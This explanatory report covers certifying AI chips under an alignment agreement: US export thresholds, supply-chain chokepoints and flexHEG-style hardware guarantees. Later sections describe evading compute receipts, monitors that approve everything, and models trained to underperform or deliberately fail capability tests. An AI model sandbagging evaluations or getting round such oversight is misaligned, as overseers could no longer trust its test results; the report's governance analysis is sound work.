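# Certifying which AI chips and systems fall under an agreed alignment standard

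## The hardware, the parties and the problem of scope

Certification of AI hardware is a proposed way to check that states or companies follow shared rules on artificial intelligence. A body that all sides accept would confirm that particular AI chips, or computers built from them, meet agreed technical requirements. As of December 2026, no agreed scheme of this kind exists, and no group of states has settled which chips it would cover or who would test them. There are published proposals, and a few national rules already sort chips into classes for other purposes.

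The parties to an agreement are the states that accept it, though in a private arrangement they could be companies. They would accept an alignment standard, a set of requirements on how developers train, test and run AI models. The standard applies to hardware only indirectly, because a chip has no values to align. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rule that states might want, which would require developers to test future frontier models for how far they increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying them widely. To check compliance, a rival state has to know which model the developer really trained, and with what data and code. Because the training happens on chips, hardware that kept a trustworthy record of its work, or refused work outside agreed limits, would make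 the rule checkable. Certifying a chip cannot show whether the rule itself reduces the danger, which Baker and colleagues point out is a separate question.

### From chip to cluster

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many calculations at once. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is more specialised. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, explains that this can make a TPU faster or more efficient at AI work than a general-purpose chip.

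AI chips do little on their own, so manufacturers mount several in a server with ordinary processors and networking parts, stack the servers in racks, and wire the racks into a cluster that can work on a single model. The line between chip and machine is no longer clear. Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, told an audience in Taipei in October 2026 that the company's Vera Rubin platform includes central processors, data-processing units and networking as well as the GPU, according to Newtalk's *輝達：與鴻海密切合作 逾10廠投入打造Vera Rubin* (2026). A single rack of one version holds 72 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 2026 Vera Rubin Rack Ramp Without a Volume Target* (2026). In hardware certification, "system" means a server or cluster of this sort, not an AI model.

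A scheme also needs to group chips into populations, since nobody will negotiate over millions of units one at a time. A population is a set of manufactured units that the scheme treats alike, such as one chip model, one production batch or everything made after a certain date. Certifying a population relies on the claim that its units are the same. Certifying a system raises a different problem, because someone can rewire a cluster after an inspection.

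### Measuring computing power

The basic unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers held in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second measures speed. Rules use both, and they are easy to confuse. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP, as Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recounts. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 9.9 × 10^14. One H100 working flat out would reach the EU's figure after

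10^25 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 1.01 × 10^10 seconds,

which is about 320 years. Ten thousand of them would get there in under twelve days. Real training runs take longer, since chips do not sustain their peak speed, but the sum shows why most proposals worry about large collections of chips and not about the odd one.

The length of the numbers matters too. A 16-bit number carries more precision than an 8-bit number and costs more to multiply. Total processing performance (TPP) allows for this by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation. For the H100:

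990 × 16 = 15,840.

The chip runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, at roughly 1,980 trillion operations per second, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same result (1,980 × 8 = 15,840). US export rules set some of their thresholds using this measure.

Researchers tend to measure the world's total stock of chips in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, from the research group Epoch AI, calculates these by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The world total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. That total is an estimate, and most of the underlying uncertainty intervals span a factor of about two. The conversion also relies on specification sheets. Two chips with the same TPP can differ a good deal in useful output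 if one spends more time waiting for data from memory, so a legal threshold set in either TPP or H100-equivalents will treat some unlike chips alike.

### Why agreements target hardware

Ansari gives the usual case for regulating computing power, which is that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, and counting operations gives a rough measure of what a model can do. Data and algorithms have these properties to a lesser degree. A dataset, for example, can be copied without removing the original. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verifiable controls are easier to place on computing hardware than on the other inputs because hardware is a physical asset.

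Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' self-reported figures for training compute, and that none of them set up an independent technical way to check those figures. Certified hardware is supposed to provide that check.

The weak point of the argument is that computing power is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between them changes over time. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, and several small data centres may be able to train one model together. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that both trends go badly for the inspector, and still conclude that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after a few years of serious effort. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, watching known facilities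 and tracking new chips remain workable, though both take more resources. Finding hidden facilities becomes unworkable, because a small data centre looks like any other building. If they are right, it is better to establish what a chip is at the factory than in the field, where someone has to find it first.

### Who makes the chips

Hardware is also attractive because so few companies can make it. Nvidia leads the first stage, design, and contracts out manufacture. In the last quarter of 2025 it shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million H100s, about 65.5% of the total for the five largest designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google followed with 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei each shipped fewer than 230,000.

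A chip designer without a factory sends its plans to a foundry, a contract manufacturer that prints circuits onto silicon discs. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC held a record 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. Those shares cover all foundry work, and they understate TSMC's share of the advanced logic chips that matter here, since Koopmanschap and Barten credit it with making almost all of them. The most advanced production depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

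An AI processor is of little use without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. Three firms dominate this market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix took 50% of revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (figures are rounded), according to *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). Their order can change, as Samsung's share was 21% only a quarter earlier.

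China is trying to enter the market for high-bandwidth memory. Its memory maker CXMT plans to start producing HBM3E, the generation that still brings in most of the industry's revenue, although as little as 20% of its output is usable, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts SK hynix's figure at around 70%. According to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese maker yet had such memory in volume in late November, though Huawei was shipping its own, whose manufacturer was not named. This should worry anyone designing a tracking scheme, because the industry's concentration was supposed to rule out critical parts with no known manufacturer.

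Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one finished unit. The leading method is TSMC's CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at comparable scale or yield. Intel offers a competing technology, EMIB. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that CoWoS capacity remained very tight (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that the shortage persisted into September, with Nvidia and Apple dominating TSMC's advanced capacity. For a certifier, packaging is a convenient bottleneck because the chip is nearly complete but has not yet shipped to a customer.

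Server assembly is less of a bottleneck. Taiwan's Foxconn is the largest assembler. Udinmwen (2026), in *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market*, reports that it has more than ten plants working on Vera Rubin and aims to build half of the world's AI servers within a few years. But ASUS also ships Vera Rubin racks. Ownership of the hardware is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

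Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from fabrication to its installation in a monitored building, and that in the worst case the parties could halt production. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty. Sovereignty is likely to cause the first problems, because nearly all the chokepoints in the supply chain are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands. China would have to trust certificates from foreign factories and open its own to inspectors.

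Time is the other constraint. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would take 18 months to four years to build security mechanisms into chips, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. The industry would therefore have to stay as concentrated as it is now for five and a half to eight years. CXMT's poor yields suggest that the leading firms really are ahead, but also that a determined producer will start production anyway and discard most of its output.

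### Three products and three questions

A hypothetical chip maker, Corvane, has three products: a data-centre chip with a TPP of 16,000, a gaming card at 3,200 and a phone chip at 160. When a new agreement comes into force, which of the three does it apply to?

A TPP threshold of 10,000 covers only the data-centre chip, but five gaming cards have the same combined TPP, and a buyer could fill a warehouse with them. Lowering the threshold to 3,000 would bring home gaming computers under the agreement. If Corvane has sold a hundred million phones, their chips have the combined TPP of a million data-centre chips. Phones are excluded because they are scattered and poorly connected, which is a fact about the system that the chip's TPP doesn't measure. This is the problem of scope, and much of the literature avoids it. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, observe that an agreement must specify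 which chip types to track, but they consider only AI accelerators and leave consumer GPUs to later research.

A product is covered if it falls within the agreement's scope, but it may still not meet the standard. Suppose the standard requires a security processor, and Corvane began adding one to its data-centre chip in March. Chips made in February and April have the same name and run at the same speed, and the agreement covers both, but only the April chips can be certified. If the gaming card falls outside the scope, it needs no certificate and its owner has broken no rule, so an inspector who treats every uncertified product as illegal will often be wrong.

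An inspector looking at a rack of 72 identical modules needs a way to tell the chips apart. Labels are easy to fake. A serial number is better if she can compare it with a registry, a record of individual chips, their owners and their locations, but serial numbers can also be copied. The chip might offer an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about its identity or software, but then she has to trust whoever put the signing key inside it. None of these methods shows what hardware is in the room next door.

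### The proposals so far

Proposals for answering these questions are either treaties or technical designs. Among the treaties, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft agreement would gather AI chips into monitored facilities. Ansari summarises several others. Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, along with an agency modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. Al Ramiah and colleagues' Global Compute Pause Button would build tamper-proof caps into chips, so that a chip stops after a set number of operations. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional AI safety treaty under which the parties verify one another's compliance.

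The best-known design is flexHEG, a proposed security processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure that would check or restrict what an AI chip does. Harack and colleagues propose installing purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and connecting it to a separate facility that all sides have inspected, where checks could run without exposing secrets. Baker and colleagues describe six overlapping layers, from security features on the chip to whistleblower programmes, and warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under attack.

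Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such documents policy by policy. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track production. Four rely on verification mechanisms inside the chip, and only three would send inspectors into the fabrication plants. Koopmanschap and Barten do not list hardware certification among the policies, although every registry and tracking scheme requires someone to decide first which chips it covers.

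## What a certificate would say about a chip

A certifier can certify whether an agreement applies to a chip (scope) or that the chip meets the standard (conformity). Scope usually depends on measurable facts such as speed, and sometimes on who uses the chip. Conformity depends on features that a designer has added, and on whether they still work.

Hardware would fall into three classes: not covered, covered and certified, and covered but uncertified. Hardware outside the scope forms a single class because the question of conformity applies only to covered hardware. If Corvane, the hypothetical chip maker, put a security processor in its gaming card, the card would still not be covered.

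Covered but uncertified chips include those that failed a test, lost their certificate, predate the standard, or would pass but have never been tested. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, and the parties have to decide how to treat chips without one. They might ban these chips or let owners run them under inspection.

Suppose an inspector counts 1,000 processors in a data centre, of which 600 are certified data-centre chips, 100 are uncertified ones and 300 are gaming cards outside the scope. If she reports every processor without a certificate as a violation, she gets a rate of 40%. The correct rate is 100 out of the 700 covered chips, or about 14%. The opposite mistake, treating an out-of-scope chip as certified, is more dangerous. Corvane might hold a letter confirming that its gaming card falls below the performance threshold, and its sales staff might present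 the letter as a safety certificate. Buyers would then believe that someone had examined the card's security, although the test measured only its speed.

### Testing that a chip stays under a limit

The United States already has a scope test for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, used to presume that it would refuse licences to sell advanced AI chips to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a processor and its memory. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both limits.

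A chip has to be under both limits, which the rule joins with "and". McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* instead joins them with "or", which would admit a chip of any speed as long as its memory was slow enough. The exporter still needs a licence for a chip that passes the test, and the bureau can still refuse it. The test only determines which licensing policy applies.

An independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The lab can test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip, and the rule sets no sample size. It measures TPP, memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of the chip's connections to other chips and the amount of memory in the package, and confirms that none exceeds the figure in the licence application. The lab must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from China, or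 from another country under a US arms embargo, may control it, and it may earn nothing from the sale except its fee. The exporter files the lab's certificate with the bureau before shipping. The bureau can disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason, and exporters who relied on that lab then lose access to case-by-case review until they name another.

An international scheme could probably reuse the sampling and independence rules, but probably not the nationality rule, because China is unlikely to accept certificates from labs that must be American and that a US agency can dismiss at will.

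Testing in US labs can also incur a tariff. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, so the exporter has to bring them into the United States for testing, and a 25% tariff on some AI chips took effect on the same day as the rule. Chips that enter for the required tests would presumably be subject to it, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The tariff applies to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, and to a second, narrower band higher up, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of 15,840 but a memory bandwidth of only about 3,350 GB/s, so it is eligible for case-by-case review but not subject to the tariff. A certificate that a chip is "covered" therefore needs to name the rule that covers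 it.

A laboratory can't check much of what the bureau wants to know. The exporter has to certify that sales to China will be no more than half of US sales of the same product, measured in TPP, that no American customer will wait longer as a result, and that no military user will get access, even remotely. McGuire thinks that exporters would struggle to make some of these promises credibly, and that the government would struggle to prove that any of them were knowingly false. The H200s sold under the volume cap could all pass the lab's test, and McGuire estimates that the cap would still allow about a million of them, enough to raise the AI computing power installed in China in 2026 by 250% compared with Chinese chips alone.

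The Bureau of Industry and Security confused speed with safety almost at once, when its press release described the testing as a check of the product's "performance and security". The lab checks performance, but nothing in its instructions concerns whether a chip resists tampering or can report its location. The rule's security conditions cover the buyer's premises and customer screening, and the exporter vouches for those.

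Few chips have gone to China under the rule, so its testing conditions have barely been tried. In January Chinese customs reportedly stopped clearing H200s, and officials told companies not to buy them unless necessary, according to Mayer Brown. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that exports had so far been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) puts each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

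Chinese companies that may not buy advanced Nvidia chips could still rent time on them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule to address this, which takes effect after 90 days. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that exporters will need a licence for advanced chips bound for overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to such companies. Two identical chips can now have a different legal status because their owners have different customers, so neither testing a chip nor certifying it at the factory can establish whether its later use will comply with the rule.

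### Testing that a chip has the right features

Other proposals would reward chip makers for building in security. In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper on technical features that could exempt AI chips, and computers containing them, from US export classifications. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) compares two of these mechanisms with its own. With offline licensing, a chip stops working unless an authority keeps renewing a cryptographic licence. With a "fixed set", a chip works only as part of a small cluster.

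Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* turns a similar idea into draft rule text. At the time, US rules let a company in a partly restricted country receive chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Burga would cut this allowance to 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, in countries where he suspects smuggling, and restore the original figure for chips with a "High Security" certificate. The allowance was part of an export framework that the Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would rescind, so the quotas are out of date, but the certificate's design would carry over to other rules.

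To earn the certificate, a chip maker would have to show either that its product can prove it has not moved to a forbidden destination, or that the product becomes much less useful for activities such as training dual-use AI models, especially in such a destination. A chip could prove it has not moved there by answering signals from nearby trusted servers, because the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. In either case, the protection would have to resist tampering or show traces of it. Burga also wants the cost of defeating the protection to rise with the number of chips, so that a smuggler could not unlock ten thousand chips by paying only once.

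Approval would apply to a whole chip model, whereas the January 2026 rule has a lab sample every shipment. One approval per model suits a claim about design, because chips with the same design should have the same features. But one flaw can then cast doubt on every chip of that model. Burga's draft therefore requires exporters to report any tampering they learn of and lets the bureau revoke the certificate. The January rule has a procedure for removing labs but none for decertifying chips. That makes some sense, because a chip's speed is unlikely to change much after testing, whereas its security can fail on the day somebody publishes an attack.

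Burga argues that his scheme carries little risk, since even if every protected chip were easy to crack, exports would be no freer than before. He would not use it for China or Russia, because a determined state might get round the protections. This is a serious limitation for an alignment agreement between the United States and China, which would need certificates that hold up against the states Burga excludes. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, expect secure chips to help manufacturers reach more customers, but think governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls.

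An agreement would do better to keep certified chips in scope and give their owners lighter duties than to exempt the chips altogether. An exemption based on a security feature is justified only while the feature works, but inspectors would have no reason to look at an exempt chip again.

Congress may make conformity mandatory for American exports. In November 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says people at Nvidia told him, though never in writing, that the company could meet them.

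Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, every covered chip sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. One permitted mechanism is a periodic audit of the buyer's site, which is not a feature of the chip. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, reads the bill as accepting any one of about four options, with the choice left to the Commerce Department. On that reading, one chip could conform because it responds to location signals and another because the buyer's site is audited, so a useful certificate would have to name the mechanism.

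### FlexHEG and its two modes

Location checks serve export control, but an alignment standard concerns what developers do with their chips. Petrie and colleagues set out a design for that purpose, called flexHEG, in a report that ARIA commissioned.

The AI chip and its memory are sealed in a tamper-resistant enclosure. A second, simpler chip, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read, encrypt and sign whatever passes through. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets on both chips, including the private key that signs the device's statements. A manufacturer could also have the circuit blow thousands of microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. Because the circuit is separate from the guarantee processor, nobody can trigger it remotely. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that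 rival states can audit it. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security and the complexity of the rules.

In verification-only mode, the owner can run anything. The guarantee processor keeps records, and the owner decides whether to show other people a signed summary. The hardware does not penalize an owner who refuses, so the parties need another penalty, such as ending chip sales. In ruleset mode, the guarantee processor blocks any work that breaks the rules it holds. Firmware updates can change those rules, and either the owner alone or a group of states acting together could have the power to approve updates. To keep devices up to date, each could stop working unless its owner installs an update about every three months. Petrie and colleagues also describe an intermediate option, in which owners bind their own devices to a set of rules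 for a fixed period and can prove this to others.

The two modes call for different certificates. For verification only, the certifier has to vouch that the signed records are accurate and that nobody can forge them. For a ruleset, the certifier also has to vouch that the blocking works, and state which rules are installed and who can change them. An update can change what a device permits without changing the hardware, so a certificate that named only the chip model would be almost useless.

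The advantage of ruleset mode over verification alone depends on how many chips have it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a developer willing to break the rules openly could switch to ordinary chips. Enforcement is worthwhile when nearly every new data-centre chip includes it, since even stolen or smuggled chips would then block forbidden work. Unlike verification-only devices, however, these chips would give whoever controls the rules easy and far-reaching power over other people's computers.

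### What a device could check

Training compute is the easiest requirement to automate. Each guarantee processor counts the operations behind every intermediate result and attaches the count as a signed receipt. If three groups of devices use 2 × 10^23, 3 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^23 operations to train one model, the combined receipt could show the total, 9 × 10^23, or only that the total was below 10^24.

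It is harder to prove that something did not happen. An operator who wants to show that no secret training run took place has to account for all of its capacity. A thousand H100-class chips running flat out for 30 days could perform

1,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × (2.592 × 10^6) ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 operations.

If receipts for declared work and verified idle time account for all of the chips' capacity, those chips had no room for a hidden run. A developer could still get around this method by doing some of the computing elsewhere and bringing in the results as "training data", or by training several specialist networks, each under the limit, and combining them into one larger system. Petrie and colleagues think the first problem is probably solvable. They also think that splitting a model reduces its performance, so a somewhat lower limit would compensate for the second.

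**Running approved models only** is also well suited to hardware. An authority signs a model together with its safeguards, and the device runs nothing else. Developers could encrypt the model so that only specific devices can open it. This would fix a weakness in current practice. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) notes that nobody outside a company can prove that the model serving its customers is the one that went through safety testing. The device establishes the model's identity, but the approval is a human judgement. Petrie and colleagues warn against making it irrevocable, because a model's dangers may be discovered long after release.

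**Required evaluations** are tests of a model's abilities or behaviour. A device can prove that a given test ran on a given model at set points during training, and it can halt the training if the score crosses a threshold, but it can't show whether the score is meaningful. It can also keep the model secret from the tester and the test secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model for the questions. Researchers have already built a prototype of this two-way secrecy with existing security hardware, according to Petrie and colleagues.

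**Compute spent on supervision** is a more unusual candidate. Aarne and Petrie suggest that developers might have to devote a minimum amount of computing to monitoring each model in use. With a 5% quota, a model that performed 10^20 operations in a day would need 5 × 10^18 operations of monitoring, and a device could count both. The developer would choose the type of monitoring, so it could meet the quota with a monitor that approves everything. The idea still has merit, because a quota removes one of the two reasons Aarne and Petrie give for skimping on supervision, which is that it uses computing power. The other reason is that supervision interrupts the model's work, so a developer might still prefer such a monitor.

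**Absence of deception** is the hardest property to certify. A device could run a general test for deceptive behaviour, or a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, but researchers don't yet have a version of either that they trust. Aarne and Petrie hope future research will produce both. Until then, a guarantee processor has no definite criterion for enforcing a rule that a model must not deceive its users.

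### From certified hardware to aligned AI

The candidates get harder to check as they get closer to what people mean by alignment. To get from a certified chip to an aligned model, one needs an argument with at least five premises:

1. The chip matches its certificate, and nobody has tampered with it.
2. The device records and restricts computing accurately.
3. All the computing that matters takes place on certified devices.
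4. A model that meets the checked requirements is aligned.
5. The model stays aligned after release, and people put it to acceptable uses.

The first two premises are engineering claims, and they depend on oversight of the factories as well as a sound design. Ruiloba Portilla advises some caution about these claims because researchers have repeatedly broken hardware security features, and a manufacturer cannot patch a flaw in the silicon after the chip has shipped.

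The third premise is about coverage, since perfect receipts from one building don't show what happens in another. Aarne and Petrie reply that a company gains little from secretly training a model it can never release, because releasing it would expose the undeclared training run. This is a fair point about commercial developers, but it applies much less to a government that wants a model for its own use.

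Alignment appears only in the fourth premise, which no improvement in the hardware can establish. The objection is that nobody has an automatic test of alignment that remains reliable when the developer wants the model to pass. Petrie and colleagues largely accept this. They say that making evaluations robust against models trained to underperform is a very difficult open problem, and they doubt that developers' devices could at first evaluate many safety properties automatically.

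They and Aarne suggest several ways around it. Human testers could question a model through the device without seeing the model's inner workings. This gives up full automation and some privacy but protects the developer's main secrets. Receipts from training might show that nobody had taught the model to fail a test on purpose, although Petrie and colleagues think this would be very hard to do while protecting those secrets. The parties could also settle for proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other machines, since a model without that ability is safe in that respect whatever its goals. However, a model can fail a test of ability on purpose.

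Their remaining reply is that research will improve and that the rules on the chip can change with it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal rests partly on this hope. O'Gara and colleagues add that new hardware takes so long to reach the market that researchers cannot wait for the policy question to settle. This is a good reason to develop the hardware now, but not to print the word "aligned" on a certificate. If the first three premises hold and the fourth does not, the parties still benefit, because each can believe what the other reports about the size of its training runs and the tests it performed.

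A different objection to the fifth premise is that misuse is not a property of a computation. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a model that searches software for security holes. The search is the same whether the user means to repair the holes or exploit them, and the device cannot reliably detect which. They make a similar point about drones, where the chip would have difficulty detecting that it was flying a drone, let alone identifying the cargo as parcels or bombs. Better alignment research would not remove this difficulty, because a model can behave just as its developers intended and still help someone who has lied about his purpose.

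A device that cannot detect misuse could still make it harder by limiting who can compute and with what. It could run only in an approved region, only with a current licence, or only on models with approved safeguards. It could also block large training runs that no authority has approved, and perhaps some kinds of hazardous biological data. Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could supply the context that the chip lacks. Aarne and Petrie consider having a trusted third party tell devices the context of each request, but note that this party would have considerable power over what everyone else's chips may do.

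## Drawing the line by chip performance

The most developed legal definition of an AI chip is entry 3A090 in the US export control list. It sorts chips mainly by measurable properties, and exporters need a licence to send most of the chips it describes to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the entry in October 2022 and tightened it a year later because Nvidia had built chips that fell just outside it. Nvidia then built another chip that fell just outside the tightened entry. An alignment agreement would have different aims, but its drafters would face the same difficulty, since a manufacturer who knows the limit can design chips to stay below it.

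### What each measure captures

Most AI arithmetic repeats a single step, the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. By convention, this counts as two operations. The full text of 3A090 appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which gives the exact formula for TPP:

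TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length),

added up over all the processing units on the chip. A chip that performs 300 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulates per second scores 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800. TPP measures raw speed, which largely determines how fast a chip can train a model.

**Performance density** is TPP divided by the area of the chip's dies (individual pieces of silicon) in square millimetres. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced chips, count towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding memory or silicon with older, planar transistors to the package. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the measure is meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one.

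Suppose Corvane's data-centre chip, with its TPP of 16,000, has an area of 800 mm² and therefore a density of 20. Corvane could avoid a simple TPP limit of 4,800 by splitting the design into four chips of 4,000 each. Each chip would still have a density of 20, however, so a density limit would cover it. 3A090 applies its density limits only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, so Corvane could still avoid them by splitting the design into eleven chips, although eleven are much harder to connect than four.

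**Memory bandwidth**, in bytes per second, is the number of data lines between processor and memory times the bits per second on each line, divided by eight. A stack of high-bandwidth memory with 1,024 lines running at 6.4 billion bits per second delivers about 819 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Bandwidth matters most for running a finished model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory, but the limit in 3A090 applies only to memory that is not yet packaged with a processor. It covers memory with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre of package area. The stack above would have about 7.4 GB/s per square millimetre if it occupied 110 mm².

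**Chip-to-chip bandwidth** is the total rate, in both directions, over a chip's external connections. An H100 has 18 high-speed links of 50 GB/s each, for a total of 900 GB/s. This measure reflects how well chips work together, because chips training one model have to keep exchanging intermediate results. The January 2026 testing rule requires traffic between a chip and its memory to count as either memory bandwidth or chip-to-chip bandwidth, so a designer can't hide memory bandwidth by routing it through a network link.

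The remaining test is whether the chip is **designed or marketed for data centres**. If it is neither, and its TPP is below 4,800, 3A090's processor limits do not apply. This exclusion mostly benefits gaming cards.

### The chips that avoided the 2022 limits

The original definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a chip-to-chip bandwidth of at least 600 GB/s. Nvidia's main data-centre chip at the time, the A100, met both limits, with a score of 4,992 and links totalling 600 GB/s.

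Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with eight active links instead of twelve. This cut its link bandwidth to 400 GB/s, which took it outside the definition without slowing its arithmetic. The H800 was a similar version of the H100, with link bandwidth cut from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s.

Slower links hamper a large cluster, but engineers can arrange the work so that chips communicate less. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. By October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that some chips its limits did not cover were nearly as good for training as those they did.

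The 2023 revision dropped the bandwidth condition, although the bureau told one commenter that it was keeping it. The revision also specified what counts as an operation. The 2022 text did not define the word, and a commenter worried that it could cover any data processing, including the work of a network router.

The revised entry has two tiers. A data-centre chip falls into the upper tier if it has

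- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

It falls into the lower tier if it has

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The 2023 rule let exporters ship lower-tier chips to China if they notified the bureau and it did not object within 25 days. Upper-tier data-centre chips needed a licence.

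These limits still appear to be in force. A November 2026 rule changed other parts of the regime, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no changes to the chip limits.

The table applies both versions to six Nvidia chips, using published or widely reported specifications. Bandwidths are in GB/s, and densities are calculated from approximate die areas.

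| Chip | TPP | Density | Chip-to-chip bandwidth | Memory bandwidth | 2022 limits | Current limits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Inside | Upper tier |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | Outside | Upper tier |
| H100 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 900 | 3,350 | Inside | Upper tier |
| H800 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 400 | 3,350 | Outside | Upper tier |
| L4 | 1,936 | 6.6 | 64 | 300 | Outside | Upper tier |
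| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Outside | Outside |

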